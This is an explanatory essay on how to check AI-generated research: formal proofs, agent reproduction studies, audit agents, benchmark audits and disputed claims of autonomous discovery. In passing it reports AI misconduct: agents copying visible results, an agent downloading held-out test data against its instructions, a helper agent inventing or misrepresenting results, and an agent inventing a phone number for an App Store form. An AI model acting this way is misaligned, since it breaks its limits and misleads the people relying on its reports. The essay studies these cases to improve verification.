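Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, however convincing it looks to a person. But Lean checks whether the proof establishes a statement written in Lean, and somebody has to decide whether that statement means the same thing as the claim in the paper.

A small mistake can make a formal statement much easier to prove. Suppose a paper claims that every map of a certain kind needs at least five colours, but its Lean definition of that kind is wrong and no map satisfies it. Lean will then accept a very short proof, because any statement about all members of an empty set is true. Lean also evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula can look the same as the one in the paper but mean something different.

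To compare the two, the checker first reads the formal statement and every definition it uses. Proving that at least one object meets the definitions shows that they aren't empty, and testing them on examples with known answers can expose other errors. A mathematician who hasn't seen the paper can also help by restating the formal statement in ordinary words.

The checker should take a quick look at the proof itself too. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a file can load even if its proof is incomplete. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of the files contained a "sorry". A file without a "sorry" can still rely on extra assumptions, which authors can add as axioms, so the checker should also have Lean list the axioms behind each theorem.

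A valid proof of the right statement can still be less new than its authors suggest. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the August proofs. Scientific American later reported that the key step in one of them combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. In that account, nobody disputed the proof, but finding the earlier work took mathematicians who knew the field.

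### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results have no Lean proof.

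For a result with a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on the statement, its definitions and whether the result is new. If there is no Lean proof, somebody has to read the whole argument. OpenAI acknowledges that results without Lean proofs may contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already noted that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

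The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, which suggests that the three depended on each other. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Lean would have rejected a sign error within a formal proof, but not one in the statement being proved. Techno-Science doesn't report who found the error, so it's unclear whether the removal counts as an outside check. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these manuscripts should look up its current version, since the archive records corrections and removals.

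Outside confirmation will take longer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, has not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts or the model's name.

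The missing prompts don't affect whether a proof is correct, and neither does the number of attempts if Lean has accepted the proof and the statement is right. The number matters more for an informal proof, because a model that attempts 4,000 problems can produce many wrong proofs. If people or models keep the most convincing ones, some of those may be wrong in ways that are hard to see.

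## Use agents as checkers, and measure their errors

Very few organisations could have experts read 722 manuscripts, and even ordinary papers take a lot of work to check. Reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, and the American Economic Association spends roughly $750 per article on its data editor's work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) cite both figures in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Agents can do some of this work by rerunning code, comparing tables and searching logs. But an agent's verdict is hard to use until somebody has measured how often the agent passes false results and rejects true ones.

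### What a verdict is worth

Suppose an agent checks 100 claims, of which 20 are false. It catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| True claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A third of the flags are mistaken, so anyone who treats a flag as a refutation will reject eight true claims. The passes are more reliable, since only four of the 76 are wrong. Overall, the agent is right about 88 claims, only eight more than an agent that passed everything.

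The share of flags that are mistaken also depends on how many claims are false. If only five of the 100 are false, the same agent catches four of them and wrongly flags nine or ten true claims, so about 70% of its flags are mistaken.

Published tests usually report recall and precision. Recall is the share of false claims that the checker catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Some tests give only the F1 score, which combines the two:

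F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the F1 score is 0.73. An F1 score doesn't show whether a checker mostly misses false claims or mostly flags true ones. It also depends on the mix of claims, so a score from a test where half the claims are false will overstate how well the checker does on a paper where few are.

### Agents that reproduce papers

An agent can check a paper by redoing its analysis. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had already classified all 48 as fully reproducible. A language model wrote a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write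 new code to fill in the tables. It never saw the paper, because in early trials agents that could see the results often copied them.

The study tested seven pairings of four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5) with four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). Most of the comparisons concern regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity varies with another. Depending on the pairing, 78% to 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. GPT-5.4 had both the highest rate, in OpenCode, and the lowest, in mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode, more than 80% of its coefficients also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval.

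These percentages exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 81% of the published coefficients, so it recovered the right sign for about 74% of the full set.

The published results were reproducible, so an agent working as a checker would raise a false alarm whenever it got a sign wrong, and even the best pairing got 9% of signs wrong. The average paper has 107 coefficients, so a rule that fails a paper over one mismatch would fail nearly every paper. Results also varied between runs. When two of the pairings ran 20 papers three times, more than 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly. It therefore makes more sense to judge whole tables, or to run the agent several times and check only the coefficients behind the main claim.

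Another agent compared the new code with the original to find the causes of the mismatches. The most common cause was that the paper left out or misdescribed something the original code did. Mistakes by the reproducing agent came next, and missing data and faulty descriptions of the methods explained many of the rest. One paper, for example, didn't specify which number stood for Democrats in its data. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. A mismatch like this shows that the paper's description is incomplete, not that its result is wrong. The ranking of causes is somewhat uncertain because the agent that assigned them ran on GPT-5.4, one of the models being tested.

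Agents did much worse on *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a test with 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. For each task, an expert chose a claim from a published paper and built a private workflow to show that the task was feasible. The agent gets the paper and the specialist software and must submit a program that reproduces the result. The evaluator deletes the agent's output files and reruns the program from scratch without a network connection. Automatic checks and GPT-5.6 Sol then score only the output of this run against a hidden list of criteria.

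The best of ten configurations, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, earned 59.08% of the credit on average but scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks (13.98%). On 71 tasks, none of the ten configurations reached that threshold.

| | 48-paper study | PaperBenchX |
|---|---|---|
| What people had shown beforehand | The original code gives the published results | An expert's workflow runs and produces the required evidence |
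| The agent's work | Statistics on supplied data | Mostly simulations in specialist software |
| Published results | Hidden from the agent | Visible to the agent |
| Best result by a lenient measure | 91% of signs match | 59% of the credit |
| Best result by a strict measure | Over a fifth of tables within 2% on average | 14% of tasks above 90% |

Much of the gap between 91% and 14% comes from the definition of success. A coefficient can have the right sign and still be twice its proper size. In PaperBenchX, an agent can get many parts right and still fail the task. On a smartphone antenna task, for example, GPT-6 Astra's simulation ran and matched several secondary measurements, but it missed the paper's central target and scored 43.5%. The two studies look much more alike by the strict measures, although a table and a task aren't equivalent units.

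Across all configurations in PaperBenchX, agents earned about 62% of the credit for building the models and for running them, but only 43% for showing that the output supports the claim. The exact scores call for some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol graded every submission, including its own, and the top-scoring model comes from the same company as the grader. Wu and colleagues tested the grader on deliberately corrupted submissions, but they don't report how often it agrees with human experts.

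In a field this difficult, a successful reproduction is much stronger evidence about a claim than a failed one. Suppose an agent reproduces 14% of true claims and, through luck or lenient scoring, 2% of false ones. If a claim initially has a 20% chance of being false, a success lowers that to about 3%, but a failure raises it only to about 22%.

The 2% is invented because the real figure can't be calculated from either study. Both sets contain only results that people had already found to be reproducible, so they can be used to measure how often agents fail on good results, but not how often they approve bad ones. For example, an agent that declared every paper reproducible would make no mistakes on the 48 papers.

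ReplicatorBench (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes studies that do not replicate, so an agent can't do well by approving everything. Its agents look for new data and test the original hypothesis again. A failure on new data doesn't prove that the original analysis was wrong, but it gives the checker a claim to reject. Kohler and colleagues point out that even when ReplicatorBench withholds the original code, the agent can still read the paper and its results. Agents readily copied results in Kohler and colleagues' early trials, so a good test of a checker should include false results and also hide the expected answers.

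### People with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur and colleagues compared human and AI checking in a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams, held at seven events between February and November 2024. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead. The AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper with the original code, look for coding errors, and propose further tests of those results.

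| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, used through a chat window in 2024, so it doesn't measure what agents can do now. The AI-led teams often had to copy code and error messages between ChatGPT and their own computers. Current agents run the code and read the errors themselves, and by 2026 the best of them had solved every task on CORE-Bench, which also involves rerunning published code.

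The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams may still be relevant, because it concerns how people work with an assistant. AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have relied on ChatGPT to find problems they would otherwise have looked for themselves, though the experiment can't confirm this. The number of errors found varied a lot between teams, and human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found far more than the other teams. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no such gain.

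None of the groups found most of the errors that the organisers already knew were in some of the papers. On average, teams missed 85% of them. After adjusting for differences between the teams, the share missed was about 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for human-only teams, which implies roughly 93% for AI-led teams and 78% for human-only teams. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many false errors they reported, and the average was about 0.7 per team.

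If experienced researchers miss most of the known errors after seven hours of review, their findings are a poor standard for measuring what an agent misses. Planted errors are a better standard because whoever planted them has the full list.

### Auditing the record of a study

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test an audit agent. Their system of the same name runs long computational studies and saves its reasoning, code and data at every step. The researchers took 50 claims from a study on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The auditor had to find the altered claims by searching the saved record. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 score averaged 0.965 over five sets of alterations.

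This F1 score corresponds to between one and two mistakes per 50 claims. If all the mistakes were misses, the auditor would miss about 7% of the altered claims, and if all were false alarms, it would flag about 7% of the true ones. Even a 7% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a study with few false claims. If five of 100 claims were false, a checker that caught all five but also flagged 7% of the true claims would raise about 12 flags, seven of them mistaken.

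Most of the auditor's accuracy came from having the record. When the same auditor saw only the report, its F1 score fell to 0.268, well below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every claim. It also did worse on records from two other systems, where the evidence was harder to find. In a study by Kosmos, another AI research system, the altered report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed the change because the relevant summary only pointed to the file containing the true value. In the records of an ordinary coding agent, all three auditors missed the deletion of the report's warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. An auditor's error rate on well-organised records may therefore be far lower than its error rate on a messy archive.

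The test also covers only one kind of error. Each altered claim contradicted something in the record, so the auditor could catch it by comparing the two. If the record is wrong, as with Ganesan's backwards scorer for sorting networks, the report can agree with it and the comparison won't reveal the error. Queen and colleagues therefore describe the result as a measure of finding errors in research traces, not of scientific correctness.

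Another experiment tested whether an audit agent helps people. Eight reviewers had one hour to find planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. All eight got the paper and the code, and four also got the saved record and an audit agent.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

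The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The second group also had more evidence, so the gain can't be credited to the agent alone. Of the 33 problems this group reported, 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real faults that nobody planted, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate. There was at least one false alarm, since an audit agent withdrew its claim of a numerical error after a reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

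Audit agents also found real problems. One found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data for the protein study, against its instructions, and identified the round when it happened. The researchers returned to the checkpoint before that round, blocked access to the data, and reran the later rounds.

### Auditing a benchmark

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), an agent that looks for faults in benchmark tasks. It reads each task's instruction, environment, tests and reference answer, and can also read logs from agents that attempted the task. For each fault, it reports the severity, the file that contains the evidence and a suggested repair.

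The findings of ABA and BenchGuard (the auditor described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*) have both been compared with lists of faults that people compiled. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only full matches, and the higher one includes partial matches. Both auditors ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Auditor and benchmark | Human judgement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA on Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 faults the maintainers proposed to fix | 67–81% | 58–71% |
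| ABA on BixBench | 24 faults on BenchGuard's list | 63–79% | 50–71% |
| BenchGuard on BixBench | The same 24 faults | 54–79% | 39–68% |
| ABA on ScienceAgentBench | 12 faults on BenchGuard's list | 83–92% | 41–52% |
| BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench | The same 12 faults | 83–92% | 58% (partial matches included) |

The lists of known faults are short, so the differences between the two auditors could easily be due to chance. Both find most of these faults and also raise many flags that aren't on the lists.

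Some of those extra flags are correct, because the lists are incomplete. On Terminal-Bench 2, the researchers reviewed 11 of ABA's findings that the maintainers' fixes didn't cover, and eight were fully right. They also reviewed 56 findings of major faults from 12 well-known benchmarks, this time with Opus 4.7 as the auditor, and 73% were fully right and 91% at least partly right. On SWE-bench Verified, where ABA could also read agents' logs, 92% of 25 major findings were fully right and 96% at least partly right. These reviews measure how many flags are mistaken, but not how many faults remain in the tasks ABA didn't flag.

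This matters for the paper's main result, that 25.7% of 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks have a major fault. If the precision from the manual review held everywhere, reviewers would confirm major faults in roughly 19% to 23% of tasks. The true share would be higher than that, because ABA also missed some faults. But the review covered only 12 of the benchmarks, so the precision could be quite different in fields such as medicine, where ABA flagged 41.5% of tasks.

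An auditor's verdict also depends on the evidence it has. On benchmarks that ABA audited both with logs and from the files alone, the files-only audit found a major fault in only 53% of the tasks where the audit with logs found one.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the removed tasks had been rejecting good solutions, but also if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for faulty ones. Wang and colleagues report a test indicating that agents' failures don't explain the extra faults ABA finds in logs. Even so, a maintainer should confirm each flag before removing a task, because at least some flags are wrong.

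### Shared blind spots

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The agent in the first example caught 16 of the 20 false claims and wrongly flagged eight of the 80 true ones. Another agent with the same error rates would add nothing if it missed the same four false claims and flagged the same eight true ones.

| Rule for flagging a claim | False claims caught | True claims flagged |
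|---|---|---|
| Either agent flags it, independent mistakes | 19 | 15 |
| Both agents flag it, independent mistakes | 13 | 1 |
| Either rule, identical mistakes | 16 | 8 |

If two agents make independent mistakes, the checker can choose between catching more false claims and raising fewer false alarms, but a second agent that makes the same mistakes as the first adds nothing.

A checker from a different model family avoids self-bias, and its mistakes should be less similar to the producer's. It can also expose gaps in a description. When Claude Code and GPT-5.4 chose different codes for Democrats, their disagreement pointed to a detail missing from the description. But these studies don't measure how much changing the model family helps. The three auditors compared in the DiscoveryAgent test, for example, were all versions of GPT-5.6.

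Checkers from two model families can still miss the same errors. Both were probably trained on much of the same published research, so both may accept a common but mistaken method. They also depend on the same records. If an agent discarded nine of its ten runs and the trace doesn't show it, neither checker can discover it from the trace.

The overlap between two checkers gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. On Terminal-Bench 2, ABA found 14 of the maintainers' 21 faults, or two thirds, plus eight others that the researchers confirmed by hand. If ABA's 22 confirmed faults are two thirds of the total, there are about 33. ABA and the maintainers together found 29, so both missed about four. This estimate assumes that the two find faults independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of fault, more than four remain.

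### Where human time is best spent

Before relying on an agent, a person should measure its error rates on similar material by planting false claims among claims known to be true and recording both misses and false alarms. The planted errors should include deleted warnings and unfair comparisons as well as inflated numbers, since the auditors in the DiscoveryAgent test found a deletion especially hard to notice. The sample also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If an agent catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

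People should review the agent's flags before anyone acts on them. In the first example, reviewers read 24 claims instead of 100 and can clear the eight that are true. Checking a specific flag is also easier than searching for errors unaided, provided the agent cites the file or line behind it.

A person should also check some of the passes, because four of the 76 in the example are false. Reading ten passes at random gives only a 44% chance of finding at least one of the four, so the person should start with the claims that the paper's conclusion depends on, whatever the agent's verdict, and apply the audit steps for conclusions to those. A random sample of the other passes is still useful, mainly to check the measured miss rate.

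Experts are most useful for judging assumptions that depend on knowledge of the field. In one of DiscoveryAgent's genetics studies, the system had to identify paralogs, genes that descend from a common ancestral gene through duplication. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as one family. This made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. An audit agent helped expose the problem afterwards, but a biologist could have prevented it by reading the definition before the analysis ran.

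## Judge a claim that an AI did the research on its own

An announcement that an AI has made a discovery usually combines three claims: the result is correct, it is new, and the AI produced it without substantial human help. Each can be true without the others, so a checker should ask for separate evidence of each.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | A common way to be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A check suited to the result, such as a proof checker, a run on held-out data or a laboratory test | The answer is right, but to an easier question |
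| New | A search of papers and patents by people who know the field | The earlier work is obscure or unpublished |
| Unaided | Prompts, full traces, a list of human interventions and a count of failed projects | People steered the work or picked the one success |

### From 700 problems to four new results

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public website lists. In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind gave all 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of what remained after each check.

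| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New in whole or in part, as far as the team could tell | 4 |
| Substantial enough for a research paper | 0 |

Fifty answers were logically valid but relied on a reading that Erdős didn't intend, often one that made the problem trivial. The success rate also depends on which rows you compare. It is 6.5% for 13 of 200 graded answers, but 0.6% for four new results from 700 problems.

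Nine of the 13 good answers weren't new. Aletheia found published solutions to five of the problems. It worked out solutions to the other four, but people later found earlier ones. One of these problems was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for Chinese high school students. A 1981 paper had answered another in passing, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked it. Feng and colleagues therefore call their count of new results an upper bound.

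Earlier solutions also keep turning up for problems solved by other AI systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts AI results on Erdős problems by human involvement and earlier literature, and gives two counts for each category. By the lower counts, 81 results had little human involvement and no known precedent at first, but comparable work later turned up for 24 of them (about 30%). That leaves 57 that still appear new and had little human involvement. About twice as many, 116, involved significant human help.

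A trace can show whether an agent looked up a solution, but not whether it remembered one from training. The team searched Aletheia's logs and concluded that it hadn't copied its four rediscoveries directly from the published solutions. They still warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without crediting the source.

### Five questions about human help

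For the third claim, a checker needs to know who chose the question, what the agent had to work with, who intervened, who picked the result and how many projects failed. Most of this can be found in the prompts, traces and intervention records, but authors also need a short way to state it. Feng and colleagues propose three levels of autonomy for mathematics.

| Level | Who supplied the core mathematics |
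|---|---|
| H | People, with minor help from AI |
| C | People and AI, both in essential ways |
| A | AI, without essential human intervention |

A separate scale rates the result's significance from 0 (negligible novelty) through 2 (publishable in a research journal) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Using two scales stops high autonomy from making a minor result look important. Of the four new Erdős solutions, three rate A0 and one A1. The team's best autonomous result, a paper on constants called eigenweights, rates A2.

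They also propose a human-AI interaction card, a short table of who contributed what, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper lists three exchanges. A person asked Aletheia to compute the constants for one family of mathematical groups, then for a second and a third, and each answer was fully correct. People also wrote the final paper, but it still counts as Level A because posing the question and writing the text don't affect the rating.

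The card answers the questions about choice and intervention well, but it leaves out the failures. Elsewhere in the paper, the team explains that this result came from a wider test in which the agent made no progress on most research problems without help. A reader who saw only the card would see three successes in three attempts. A line on the card giving the number of problems tried would fix this.

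Who picked the result can also matter. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions they held back until a deadline. The DeepMind team pasted the problems in unchanged and ran Aletheia with two base models. By majority expert opinion, one run solved four problems and the other solved five. The team's headline figure is six because it counted the better answer to each problem after experts had graded both. The team discloses this, but someone who doesn't know the answers can't choose between two runs that way. According to Feng and colleagues, OpenAI's entry included five solutions that experts regard as correct, but OpenAI acknowledged giving human guidance that it didn't disclose. The two totals therefore can't be compared as measures of autonomy.

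A single human hint can decide whether a result is rated as autonomous. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Some people thought one of Aristotle's outputs had built on a human's observation, which would have meant the AI hadn't solved the problem autonomously. Kevin Barreto, who had announced the proof, explained that nobody had supplied the observation, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for the result's autonomy. Releasing a log of every prompt would let outsiders confirm this themselves. A person with a record of finding earlier solutions to such problems also searched for one to this problem and found none. Even so, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

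Other fields use different scales, and the same label can mean different things. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) goes from L0, research by people alone, to L4, autonomous research by AI. It emphasizes who has the authority to accept a result, so at L2 an AI may do much of the work while people verify it. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the development of a language model, an AI at L4 works independently towards goals that people set, and it chooses the goals itself only at L5. "Level 4 autonomy" therefore means little unless the authors name the scale.

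None of these scales helps if a developer tries many problems and publishes only the ones that worked. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) avoids this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Every model works alone on the same 68 problems, all open as of August 2026, with the same budget. Failures then count as much as successes, although somebody still has to check whether each solution is new.

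### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running on its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". A few days later, a biologist in Copenhagen replied that his group had studied the same system for years and had shared its findings with Claude.

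The system, which Anthropic named ART, is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples and asked them to search public databases for interesting new ones. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. An agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of them. The row resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery is the repeats and a partner gene beside them.

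The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the other side. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, came across the enzymes in 2022. In 2023, a company he advised filed a patent that covers them and names him as a co-inventor. His group had not published its research, but it had used Claude for three years for coding, drafting and other work. Mestre gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. He says his group had found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.

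Mestre also points out that Anthropic's agents supported their finding with data his group had analysed a year earlier, from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA made during a viral infection. He worries that Anthropic used his conversations to train later models, though he accepts that he can't be sure and that coincidences happen. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to confirm that he used Claude extensively in this research. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about the systems.

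Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work.

The first claim, correctness, seems sound but limited. The repeats are in public databases, so anyone can look for them, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a possible new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results don't demonstrate gene editing (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

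The claim of novelty may hold if "new" means first described publicly, but by Mestre's account Anthropic wasn't the first to find the repeats. A checker should read the 2023 patent to see whether it mentions the repeats or only the enzymes. If it mentions the repeats, they were already public, and Claude could have learned of them without seeing anyone's conversations.

The session transcripts give Anthropic some evidence that Claude worked autonomously. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that Claude found the system by reading its DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. The preprint links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude could plausibly have made the finding this way without Mestre's help, but a model that had absorbed a hint in training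 could leave a similar transcript.

Mestre doubts that the agents could have found such a rare system so quickly without guidance. But the speed is weak evidence of guidance, because Anthropic may have used almost 20,000 hours of agent time, with 950 agents running for 21 hours. The shared data set is also weak evidence, because two groups studying the RNA of these viruses could easily choose the same public experiment.

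Three further tests could help show whether the agents relied on prior knowledge. Someone with access to the training data could search it for distinctive phrases from Mestre's drafts. An outsider could ask the model, with its web access off, about unpublished details that nobody could work out from the DNA. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but a wrong one would prove little. A checker could also hide artificial repeats in other sequences and see whether the agents notice them as readily. If they do, they didn't need prior knowledge to notice ART, although they might still have had it. A fair version of this last test would require the exact prompts, which Anthropic's report didn't include.

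People chose the type of enzyme, supplied the examples and ran the laboratory experiments. Ratings on Google DeepMind's scale don't depend on who posed the question, so the database search could still count as essentially autonomous. "Claude found the repeats during a search that people designed" would be a fair description of the agents' part, though it is still unclear whether the finding was independent of Mestre's work.

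### Six days on an unpublished question

Anthropic's agents had a well-defined search to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question and let them decide how to investigate it. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the question comes from a good paper that isn't public yet, so the agent can't look up the answer, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work.

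The researchers ran this test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether changing a language model's internal weights can control its personality. The other was about building an alarm that detects when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each project, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, money for graphics processors and open access to the web. The researchers intervened three times: to work around a bug in the harness, to extend the original deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

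The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing setup and ran hundreds of experiments. A helper agent invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case before it reached the final papers. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The second paper's reviewer called its argument "proof by example" because the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work.

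The logs showed five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result needs, and presented negative results from small or artificial data sets as real findings.
2. When a design had a flaw, they added caveats instead of finding a better design.
3. They didn't go back far enough after a dead end. One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to the search, with more than 100 hours left.
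4. They used their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
5. They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, for example.

GPT-5.6 Sol then tried the second question in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and showed most of the same failures. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. However, it worked with a real-world data set whose data had changed over time, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

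Shadow evaluations avoid some problems of sending AI-written papers to a conference. Developers can submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in, and acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues also mention The AI Scientist v2, which had one paper score above the acceptance threshold at a workshop, though in that case readers know about the two that didn't.

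But the original authors aren't neutral graders. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may prefer their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the evaluation, and one belongs to the core team that ran it. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews. For the personality question, they have also released the agent's paper and detailed logs, so other experts can regrade the work. They have withheld the agent's paper and logs for the other question because the original human-written paper isn't public yet.

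Two cases can't establish a failure rate. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail two in a row a quarter of the time, and even a true success rate of 77% would be consistent with two failures at the usual 5% level. The logs are better evidence than the count because the same mistakes appear in different runs. The tests also required a finished paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the work with newer models.

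### The case for small, open-ended tests

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of test in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks, and people study the logs closely. They argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because an agent may fail over something unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a blocked web page. With a single task, a person can remove the obstacle and let the agent continue.

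In their first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The test cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

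Kapoor and colleagues concede that outsiders can't cleanly reproduce these tests. A test may involve a live website that has changed since the original run, and two attempts by the same agent can differ more than attempts by different agents. The researchers accept this for the sake of realism, and advise against using such tests to rank models.

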